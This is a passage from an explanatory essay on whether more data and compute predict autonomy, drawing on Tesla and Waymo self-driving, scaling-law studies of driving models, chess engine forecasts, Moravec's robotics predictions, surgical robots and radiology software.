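Tesla made a similar claim about the computer in the car. In 2016 Musk promised the necessary cameras, radar, sonar and computer only "as the technology matures". But from 2019 Tesla fitted a computer called Hardware 3 and told buyers that every car had all the hardware needed for self-driving. Some paid up to $15,000 for the software relying on that claim, according to Electrek (2026).

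| Computer | Where it is fitted | What Tesla has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | Cars built from 2019 to early 2023 | Enough for full self-driving; since April 2026, not enough |
| AI4 (also called Hardware 4) | Cars built since then | Enough for unsupervised driving |
| AI4.5 | Some recent cars | No formal announcement |
| AI4 Plus | Planned for 2027 | Twice the memory of AI4 |
| AI5 | Not yet in cars | Chip design finished in April 2026 |

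On an earnings call in April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" (Quartz, 2026). He blamed its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read data from memory), which is an eighth of AI4's. A driving network runs many times a second, and each time the chip must read the network's parameters, the numbers set in training. For example, if a chip can read 80 gigabytes a second and the car must decide 20 times a second, the network can use at most 4 gigabytes per decision. With an eighth of the bandwidth, it can use only half a gigabyte.

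About 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras to drive unsupervised. Tesla is offering the upgrade and discounted trade-ins, and Musk said it would have to set up "micro factories" in major cities to do the work (Electrek, 2026). In October, shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place for Tesla's next earnings call, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions. The question had the support of 652,900 shares, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

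Meanwhile, owners of these cars are getting a reduced version of the software, which Tesla makes by distillation (training a small network to imitate a larger one). Tesla says this version handles merges, pedestrians and traffic lights better than before. So the old computer had not reached its limit for supervised driving, although Tesla no longer thinks it can drive without human supervision.

Tesla has better evidence for its confidence in AI4 than it ever had for Hardware 3. Ordinary Model Ys with AI4 already drive in several cities as part of its robotaxi fleet, with nobody at the wheel. But *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD* (Ro, 2026) reports that the company has already revised the AI4 computer once and plans another revision, which will raise the memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes per chip. Musk also expects version 15 of FSD to completely overhaul the software's design and says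 it will run on AI4, according to the call transcript from EVwire (2026). Nobody can be sure how much computing power the finished software will need while engineers are still redesigning it. Tesla made the same kind of promise about Hardware 3 in 2019 and took seven years to withdraw it.

Hardware improvements also make it hard to tell how much of FSD's progress came from fleet miles. Since 2023 Tesla has introduced a car computer with eight times the memory bandwidth, and in the first half of 2026 alone it more than doubled the power capacity of its training computers in Texas. The software changed from hand-written rules to a neural network during the same period. FSD would probably have improved a good deal even if its fleet had stopped growing in 2023.

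### Why Waymo needed fewer miles

Kothari recounts that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo announced the 20 million total in 2020, the year its public driverless service began, and nearly all of those miles were driven with a human at the wheel. Tesla's customers had driven at least 7 billion miles on FSD, or 350 times Waymo's 2020 total, when Tesla's robotaxis first went unsupervised.

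Sensors are the most disputed of several possible explanations for the gap. Waymo's cars measure distance directly with lasers, while Tesla dropped the radar in Musk's 2016 list and now relies on cameras. Training on more miles can help a network interpret an image full of glare, but it can't recover what the camera failed to record. US regulators expanded an investigation of FSD after failures in poor visibility, according to Carscoops. Tesla treats visibility as something software can improve, and in April it upgraded its network's image processing for such conditions. Its robotaxis show that cameras can be enough on some streets, but the crash figures so far don't show that they are as safe as Waymo's.

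Waymo also prepares detailed maps of an area before it carries passengers there. Tesla says it used the same software in Dallas and Houston as in the Bay Area, so it may depend less on local preparation.

The limits on where the cars drive probably explain more, and the best evidence comes from Tesla. Lambert describes zones that cover small parts of each city and avoid the areas that are harder to drive in. In Miami the zone was mostly West Miami and a strip toward two neighboring suburbs. Under the plan for 2027, a customer's car will need supervision again as soon as it leaves such a zone, even though its cameras, its computer and the miles used to develop its software will be the same.

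Tesla's miles may also be less useful than one would expect from the total, since nearly two thirds of them were driven outside cities and robotaxis work mostly on city streets. Waymo chose to drive its test cars in the cities it meant to serve, and supplemented those miles with simulation.

Waymo differed from Tesla in all of these ways at once, so comparing the two companies can't show how much each difference contributed, but it is evidence against any single mileage threshold.

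### Tesla's reply

Tesla's answer is that its method will reach the thousandth city sooner than Waymo's, even though Waymo's gets to the first city sooner. Musk made this argument in an October 2025 call (CapEdge, *TSLA*, 2025), saying that Tesla already had millions of cars on the road that could become self-driving "with a software update" and was making a couple of million more each year. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and has to pay for each of them. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to 苏. If those cars could drive themselves wherever their owners use FSD now, Tesla would add more driverless miles in a day than Waymo adds in seven weeks.

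Tesla's early growth gives the reply some support. Tesla reached a million unsupervised miles within 15 months of starting its service with monitors aboard, while Waymo took more than two years after opening to the public. Tesla added nearly another million in the following four weeks, or about 250,000 miles a week, similar to Waymo's pace in 2023. It also expanded unsupervised rides from one metropolitan area to six in about half a year. Kothari notes that most of these cars operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

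The growth has come from Tesla's own robotaxis, though, not from a software update to customers' cars, so the mechanism in Musk's argument is still untested. Tesla has been adding zones one at a time, much as Waymo does. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla enlarged its Houston zone in October but had only 34 cars to serve it. Enlarging a zone on a map is easy, and its area is a poor measure of how much driving the cars do there.

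Musk told investors in July that robotaxi miles were growing by more than 10% a week and that safety was the constraint, according to a transcript from AllMind. He said a single injury would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down. Growth of 10% a week would multiply mileage by about 140 in a year, while Waymo's weekly mileage grew ninefold in two years. In April, Musk had said that version 14 of FSD was already significantly safer than a human. If so, the remaining obstacle is demonstrating that safety without a human in the car, rather than a shortage of training miles.

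## Scaling experiments on driving models

Researchers can't tell how much extra miles contribute by watching a fleet like Tesla's grow, because too much else changes at the same time. In scaling experiments, they try to isolate such effects by training many versions of the same model, varying its size, training data or training compute while keeping everything else as constant as they can. They then measure each version's error and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The method became well known through language models.

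The formula is usually a power law:

error = a × x^(−b)

In the formula error = ax^(−b), x is the amount of data or compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of x multiplies the error by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.2, each doubling removes 13% of the remaining error. Researchers often add a constant to the formula to represent the error that no amount of x will remove.

Keeping everything else constant can be hard. A model that has already learned from other video, for example, brings in data that the experiment doesn't count, which can distort the fitted law. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of models that generate driving video, avoided this by training every model from scratch.

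### Waymo's study of 2025

The largest published experiment on predicting traffic is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, a distance Tesla's customers together drive in under five hours. The data excluded all miles driven by the software.

The model receives a description of the scene rather than camera images. The description includes the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. From five seconds of history, the model predicts how eight of those road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It chooses each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. The training loss measures how low a probability the model gave to the movements that actually followed.

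Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets spanning more than a hundredfold range. Within one budget, a larger model trains on fewer examples. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a smaller model can't learn everything in the data and a larger one trains on too few examples. The researchers found this minimum for each budget and compared the seven.

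The lowest loss fell as a power of compute, but the curve flattened toward the end, and a power law with a floor fitted much better than one without. For a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 (±0.08) and the best number of training examples as C^0.44 (±0.06), so the exponent for model size was about 1.5 times the exponent for data. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

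The same exponents imply that making efficient use of ten times as many examples takes nearly 200 times the compute. With a design like this one, a company with a fleet the size of Tesla's would probably run short of computing power long before it ran short of miles.

The best driving models were about a fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is routine, so a model needs a lot of data before it meets less common situations. Small models suit the limited computers in cars. The researchers also tested how much extra computing helps once a model is running, by having each model generate between 8 and 1,024 possible futures. A small model that generated many futures could match a larger one that generated few, but beyond a certain point the larger model made better use of the same computing power.

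They also trained some models only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested how well these models predicted the Waymo car's own driving. Ten observed miles improved these predictions as much as two to three miles driven by a safety driver. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so miles recorded by a different kind of car might help less.

### Waymo's simulated failures

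Predicting what a driver did is an open-loop test, because the model's prediction doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its actions affect what happens next. If it drifts toward the curb, it starts the next moment closer to the curb.

For their closed-loop test, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained each model to plan a route for the Waymo car alone. They then ran it through 30-second scenarios they had picked to be interesting and varied. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, a rule selected one close to the consensus, and the car followed it for a tenth of a second. Some of the surrounding road users replayed recordings, and others were simulated and could react.

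The number of failed scenarios fell as the compute used in the main training rose. Like the loss, it followed a power law with a floor. Ren, an outside reader, notes in the blog post *Closed Loop Metrics for Earth Observation* that the failure count seems to flatten at the larger compute budgets.

Besides crashes, the test also counts a scenario as failed if the car gets much farther along its route than the human driver did, or much less far. It therefore partly measures how closely the model imitates a human, which is also what the model is trained to do. Some agreement between the open-loop and closed-loop results follows from this definition of failure.

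Waymo's public account, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), went further than the researchers did. It presents the result as the first suggestion that more data and compute can improve real-world driving, and adds that developers can begin to know this "with certainty". Baniodeh and colleagues wrote that their range of compute was too narrow to establish whether the driving measures follow a power law.

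### Nvidia's study

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and three universities trained a model on ten datasets, each twice as large as the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the researchers kept the training and test regions separate. The model is end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns the camera image directly into a planned path, here for the next three seconds.

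The open-loop error, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual position after three seconds, kept falling as the data grew. The fitted exponent was 0.396, with a floor. In the study's supplement, Naumann (2025) reports that a pure power law failed to capture the trend. The researchers used their fitted curve to estimate what further improvement would take, starting from 8,192 hours:

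| Reduction in error | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

Each further improvement takes so much more data because the error is approaching a floor. By the published fit, the error at 8,192 hours is only about 7% above that floor, so even unlimited data would not reduce it by more than that. But the floor is specific to the model. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the model's image-processing network with a larger one, increasing the total from 18 million to 31 million parameters, the new model reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

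They also tested how well their curves extrapolate. They fitted the curves to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours and estimated how much data it would take to reach the error measured at 8,192 hours, four times the largest dataset used in the fit. The estimate was 4,793 hours, a little over half the true amount. For turns it was 2,789 hours, about a third of the true amount, and for lane changes it was 10,000 hours, which was too high.

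The closed-loop results were much worse. Naumann and colleagues put their models in a realistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic, and measured how far each drove before leaving the road. The distance improved with training data up to 256 hours and then leveled off at about one kilometer, although the predictions kept improving with 32 times more data. A larger planning network didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

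### Adding rare scenarios

The carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes collected about 4 million clips of driving, or 30,000 hours. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 10,000 clips and the full set. Open-loop error fell with the number of clips as a power law with exponent 0.188. Closed-loop performance, tested in 100 reconstructed scenes, did not follow a power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips, or roughly 1,500 to 5,300 hours.

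Zheng and colleagues then kept the total at 2 million clips and changed the mix. They sorted the clips into 23 types of scenario and chose two that their model handled badly. One was joining a highway from a side road, which made up 643 of the 2 million clips. Raising that number to 2,569 cut the error there by 23%. By the fitted power law, quadrupling the whole dataset would also cut the average error by 23%, but that would take 6 million more clips instead of about 1,900. For the other scenario, a type of lane change, going from 4,972 to 21,836 clips cut the error by 33%.

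These results support Liu and Feng's argument that a few informative examples are more useful than a great many ordinary ones, and they weaken any forecast based on total miles. But they cover only two scenarios and only open-loop error. The researchers also knew which scenarios to add. A developer can deliberately add more highway merges, but not more examples of a hazard nobody has thought of.

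The model has to generalize to those hazards, and Koopman's argument about the long tail depends on how well it does. Zheng and colleagues also tested this by removing two types of scenario from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 clips, the model did noticeably worse in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million clips, the gap nearly closed, and the model handled the highway obstacle better than some scenarios it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it learned about driving fast with what it learned about passing obstacles at low speed. So engineers don't need an example of every kind of surprise, at least when the surprise is made up of familiar parts. That may be true of a mattress in the fast lane, but it probably isn't true of a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

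### Inside the models

A model might score better with more data because it understands traffic better, or because it has picked up habits that usually work. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (June 2026) tried to tell these apart. They trained models on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, some by imitating human drivers and others by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The imitating models' closed-loop scores improved with data until about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours, and then leveled off. The reinforcement learning models crashed and left the road much less often, though they trained on no more than 10,000 scenes.

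Jeon and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect particular information in a network's internal activity, to predict where each nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they did not learn to single out the nearby vehicles that were about to become dangerous. In simulated collisions, a strong signal about the other vehicle appeared only in about the last second, during which a car going 30 miles per hour travels 13 meters.

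The models also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. They seem to have relied partly on other traffic to tell where to go. This effect shrank as the amount of training data grew.

The researchers also used the probes to change what a model "expected" another vehicle to do. The model's plan changed accordingly in 113 of 181 cases, and correcting a wrong expectation often produced a safer plan. The models had at least some of the planning ability they needed, but the warning came too late for them to use it. Neither a closed-loop score nor a scaling law fitted to one would reveal this.

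### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers had doubted the value of open-loop scores for years before Waymo's study. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the best open-loop entry in a 2023 planning competition did poorly in closed loop. Another group showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration as input.

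*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains why the two kinds of test disagree. An open-loop test covers only situations that a competent human driver got into, while in closed loop the model must handle situations its own mistakes created. An open-loop test can also penalize a sensible choice, such as waiting for a cyclist where the human driver passed. The recorded traffic doesn't react to the model, and closed-loop results depend on simulator details that don't affect open-loop scores.

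Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of their models. They argue that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, and that any of these differences could hide the relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch, also think the relationship holds within one family of models but not between families. They compared seven published driving models and found no significant relationship between open-loop distance error and closed-loop score. The model with the smallest error had the second-lowest driving score.

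An open-loop score that combines collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress did much better. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked eight models almost as a closed-loop test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was a very cautious model that had the best collision score of the eight. It came third in the open-loop ranking but fifth in closed loop, where the simulator penalized it for driving too slowly. The sample is small, and the researchers took the results from other groups' papers.

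Differences between model families can't be the whole explanation, because Naumann and colleagues also varied the data for one simple design, and its closed-loop results still stopped improving. *iPad* (2025) describes a similar problem across 20 saved versions of a single model. Those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in closed loop, possibly because real drivers react and recorded ones don't. The versions came from late in training, when a model changes little, so some of this may be noise.

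The tests themselves also differed, as did the amount of data.

| Study | Most training data | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Loss falls with compute, toward a floor | Failures fall with compute, toward a floor |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Error falls with data as a power law | Safety gains slow from about 1,500 hours |
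| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Error falls with data, toward a floor | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Jeon and colleagues (imitating models) | about 200 hours | – | Little improvement after about 50 hours |

The closed-loop plateaus came at anywhere from about 50 hours of data to thousands, so they probably reflect particular models and simulators rather than a natural limit. Nvidia's model was trained on real images but had to interpret simulated ones, and it had no information about the past. Waymo's received a ready-made description of the scene, so it did not have to handle perception, which may scale less well. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of 3D object detection models, reports that more data always helped, but with diminishing returns and without the strong scaling law seen in language models. It attributes this to imperfect automatic labels and repetitive driving data.

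Later papers sometimes overstate these results. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) credits Naumann and colleagues with steady gains in closed loop as well as open loop, although they reported a plateau. Baniodeh and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with a power law in both open and closed loop, but the current version of Zheng's study reports one only in open loop. A forecaster who relied on these summaries would overestimate the evidence for closed-loop scaling.

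### What it takes to halve the failures

If simulated failures fall as C^(−b), where C is compute, then halving them takes 2^(1/b) times the compute. That is about 40 times for the exponent of 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues published, and about 6 times for the 0.396 that Naumann and colleagues published. Both exponents describe how open-loop error falls with data, so applying them to failures and compute is only an illustration. If a fraction f of today's failures would remain however much compute were added, halving the total takes even more, [(1 − f) / (0.5 − f)]^(1/b) times today's compute.

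| Share of today's failures that scaling can't remove | Compute needed if b = 0.396 | Compute needed if b = 0.188 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 40 times |
| 20% | 12 times | 180 times |
| 40% | 90 times | 14,000 times |
| 50% or more | Impossible | Impossible |

Most of these figures fall within or near the range of compute that Waymo tested, but driverless operation needs far more than a single halving. Even with no floor, gaining one of Karpathy's nines (a tenfold drop in failures) would take about 340 times the compute at the higher exponent and about 200,000 times at the lower one. Developers have gained nines with much smaller increases in compute, so most of their progress must have come from something other than making the same model larger.

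### Beyond the tested range

Baniodeh and colleagues found that a parabola fitted their open-loop distance errors better than a power law did, though both fitted well enough. If extended far enough, the parabola turns upward, which would mean that more compute makes the model worse, while the power law keeps falling. The data can't show which is closer to the truth at a thousand times the compute, and a different training method could change the curve. *DriveVLA-W0* reports that the data scaling law changes when a model also learns to predict how the scene will develop.

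None of the studies measured how often a car fails on real roads. Naumann and colleagues wrote that testing real vehicles was outside their scope. Waymo's failure count can't be converted into failures per mile, because the researchers picked unusual scenarios and did not report how often they occur in ordinary driving. A tenfold drop in simulated failures might therefore mean a much smaller or larger drop on the road.

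Rare events are mostly missing from the data as well. If Waymo's safety drivers had crashed as often as the average American, their 5.6 million miles would contain about 11 police-reported crashes and have a 6% chance of including even one death. In Koopman's harder example, a dataset of this size would include about six of the 100,000 kinds of surprise. A test set drawn from similar driving would also miss nearly all of these kinds, so measured failures could keep falling while the car remained unprepared for them.

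Simulators can fill some of these gaps by generating events that no car has recorded, and Waymo says it drives tens of billions of simulated miles partly for this purpose. But the company also says it has learned that nothing replaces miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because they reveal situations that simulators and human supervisors tend to mask.

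## Chess, surgical robots and radiology software

Chess programs can play real games against each other on a computer, whereas a driving simulator only imitates a road. Programmers could therefore measure how much stronger a program became with more computing power. By the 1980s they were using these measurements to forecast when a machine would beat the world champion.

### Search depth and ratings

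A chess program of that era generated every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on. One move by one player is called a ply. At the last ply, the program scored each position with a formula that counted the pieces and weighed features such as the arrangement of pawns. It then worked backward, assuming that each side would always choose its best move.

A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), so looking one ply (one player's move) further ahead would mean examining 38 times as many positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about six. If one reply to a move would win the program's queen, for example, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies.

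Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. An average tournament player is rated about 1500, a master 2200 and a grandmaster 2500 or more.

### What an extra ply was worth

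Ken Thompson built a chess machine called Belle at Bell Labs. According to *(Game-)tree searcher search*, in 1983 it became the first machine to earn the title of master. In the late 1970s, Thompson had Belle play 20-game matches against an otherwise identical copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth about 240 points in the first match and 170 in the second, though an estimate from 20 games can easily be off by 90 points.

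Thompson then played versions searching four to nine plies against each other in every combination. The gain from each extra ply shrank once the ratings passed about 2000. In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled that the curve was bending but nobody could tell where it would level off. He had roughly calculated at the time that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. He was speaking after the event, so he may have remembered the calculation as more accurate than it was.

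Estimates of how much strength computing buys differ.

| Estimate | Programs it describes | Rating points per tenfold increase in computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points per doubling of speed, a rule of thumb from the programmer Monty Newborn | 1970s | about 330 |
| 200 points per ply, from Hsu and colleagues | 1970s and 1980s | about 260 |
| Statistical fit by Neil Thompson and colleagues | 1957 to 2019 | 242 |
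| Last tenfold increase in search by a small modern engine | 2026 | 137 |

The statistical fit comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), whose first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson. The paper reports a similar figure, 246 points, for the board game Go. The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes an engine that reached 3,251 points at 100,000 searches per move. Earlier tenfold increases in searches gained the engine more points than the last one did, so the diminishing returns Ken Thompson found also appear at a much higher level of play.

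### The forecast of a machine champion

Hsu and colleagues built Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Ten months earlier, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, had answered "No way" when asked if a computer could do that before 2000. By 1990 Deep Thought was examining 750,000 positions a second and playing at a rating of a little over 2600. Its builders, some of whom had moved to IBM, planned a successor that would examine a billion a second.

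Each extra ply requires searching six times as many positions, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds nearly four plies to the search. At 200 rating points per ply, that comes to about 800 points, so Hsu and colleagues extrapolated to a rating of 3400, which was 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought the machine might beat him as early as 1992.

The French chess commentator Pierre Nolot objected that a machine rated 3400 would crush Kasparov, so it made no sense to promise only a serious challenge. He also thought that strategy mattered more than calculation at the top level. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated these comments for an online chess group. Hsu replied there that the 3400 figure was a "simple minded extrapolation" about which the team had reservations.

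The new machine, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give the machine's speed in both matches, so the 1990 curve can be checked against the results.

| Match | Positions per second | Rating on the 1990 curve | Expected points from six games | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 50 to 100 million | about 3,070 to 3,150 | 4.4 to 4.8 | 2 |
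| 1997 | 126 million | about 3,170 | 5 | 3.5 |

Deep Blue scored five and a half points out of twelve over the two matches, while the curve predicted more than nine. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap that wide. Deep Blue's win also came five years later than predicted, mainly because the hardware was late. The first of its chess chips arrived in September 1995, and the machine never sustained a billion positions a second. Ken Thompson's cruder estimate was more accurate. In 1997 Deep Blue searched to an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes, not counting the lines it searched much deeper.

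Deep Blue's win also depended on more than speed. Hsu (1999) recounts in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that Kasparov was level after four games in 1996, then identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the formula for judging positions, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features fixed problems from the 1996 games.

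### Why the curve worked

The forecast was still good by the standards of this field. It used the right predictor and got the order of magnitude right. It was off by five years, at a time when many chess players expected the champion to keep beating computers for much longer.

The rules of chess didn't change between Ken Thompson's experiments and Deep Blue's victory, so a gain measured in 1979 still counted in 1997, whereas a robotaxi that moves from Phoenix to San Francisco faces a different problem. Chess scores were also exact, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a program can play thousands of games without harming anyone. Kasparov's rating gave programs a public threshold to reach.

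Computing power also strengthened chess programs through a known mechanism. A faster machine examines more positions, which lets it search deeper and detect a trap one move earlier. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019.

That 88% probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and chess software improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit that includes only computing will attribute to computing much of the improvement that came from better programming. *Measuring hardware overhang* tests this by running Stockfish 8, a much later program, at the speed of an ordinary 1994 PC. The program reached Kasparov's level, so a desktop computer could have beaten the champion three years before Deep Blue did if anyone had known how to write the software. But Stockfish's developers refined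 it by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern machines, so the software improved partly because of faster hardware.

### Moravec's robots

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from that needed to match the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected that much computing power to be cheap enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

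He used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the only evidence for that fraction is the match result itself. If a 1994 PC running at roughly 70 MIPS can match Kasparov with better software, the same reasoning implies that he was using less than a millionth of his brain's power. Chess results are therefore weak evidence of how much computing power a brain is worth.

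In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls raising his estimate of the threshold from a trillion operations a second in the early 1970s to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. Each revision had a reason, such as replacing a count of neurons with a measure of brain volume. But even if computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold increase in the threshold delays the predicted date by about ten years.

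Moravec's hardware projection has held up well. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 that does roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, though it is less flexible than the general-purpose computers he had in mind.

Robots did not improve as fast as computing power. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing over the next decade should make possible machines with reptile-like senses and movement. In *Rise of the Robots*, an updated article in Scientific American (2008), he expected that by 2010 person-sized robots with lizard-like minds would do almost any simple chore, using about 20,000 MIPS. High-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS, but nobody was selling such a robot in 2010. It is too early to judge his forecast of human-level robots by 2040.

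Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked certain skills after they had as much computing power as a whole brain. He said reliability was a more immediate obstacle. Customers wanted factory robots to run for six months without trouble, and they rejected ones that worked for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Engineers could reach that standard by fixing the most common failures and then progressively rarer ones, but only on routes arranged in advance.

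### Surgical robots

The most widely used surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, reached American hospitals in 2000. Surgeons did roughly 2.7 million procedures with it in 2024. In September 2025, 10,763 systems were installed (Intuitive 2025). By the end of June 2026 there were 11,710, and surgeons were doing about 15% more procedures with them than a year earlier (Intuitive 2026).

A surgeon at a console moves the instruments with hand controls, and the robot scales down the movements and filters out tremor. Researchers grade surgical robots from Level 0, with no autonomy, to Level 5, with no human needed. In *npj Digital Medicine* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023, and rated 86% of them at Level 1, where the robot assists but the surgeon keeps continuous control.

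In April 2025 Musk wrote on X that robots would surpass good human surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five. He was replying to a post about a successful trial of Medtronic's Hugo robot in 137 operations. Surgeons controlled the robot in every operation, so the trial showed that they can operate well with it but did not test what it could do on its own.

Experiments with autonomous surgery are much smaller. In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot had sewn together sections of intestine in four live pigs, more consistently than expert surgeons. In 2025 Kim, Chen and colleagues published a system called SRT-H in *Science Robotics*. One network processes the video and produces short instructions in plain language, such as "place a clip on the duct", and another turns each instruction into movements. The researchers trained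 the system on about 17 hours of demonstrations, then tested it on a 17-step stage of gallbladder removal that involves clipping and cutting a duct and an artery.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without human help, correcting its own mistakes, though it was slower than a surgeon. The organs had been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. With only eight trials, the system's true failure rate could be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence.

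If a da Vinci procedure takes two hours on average, surgeons around the world record 17 hours of operating time about every two minutes, so a shortage of operations can't have held autonomy back. Tesla's supervised miles at least show where the driver disagreed with the car, but in most da Vinci operations no software was choosing the next step, so the surgeon had no machine decision to overrule. The recordings could still be useful as demonstrations, as the 17 hours were, if someone collected them, labeled the steps and linked them to how the patients fared. The number of procedures mostly measures how many hospitals bought the machine and how many surgeons learned to use it.

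### Radiology software

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He didn't cite a trend, but the error rate of the best program in ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, had fallen from 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015.

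The number of products did grow rapidly. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters for radiology. Demand for radiologists grew as well. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025) that American diagnostic radiology programs had offered a record 1,208 training places that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

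On some tasks Hinton's forecast about accuracy was close to right. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and a program read the same breast X-rays. The two radiologists together flagged 250 of the cancers, the program alone flagged 246, and one radiologist working with the program flagged 261. A panel of radiologists still decided which women to call back, so the study did not test whether the program could replace the department.

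A larger German study by Eisemann and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested such software in ordinary practice among 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and did not call back a larger share of women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so their choice of cases could explain some of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for this.

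Breast screening suits software unusually well. Every image shows the same body part and is taken in the same way, and the question is always whether to call the woman back. Radiologists also read scans for hundreds of other conditions, compare them with a patient's history, advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the report. Mousa cites research at three hospitals that found radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that work, a department with the same number of patients would still need about two thirds of its radiologists' time. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

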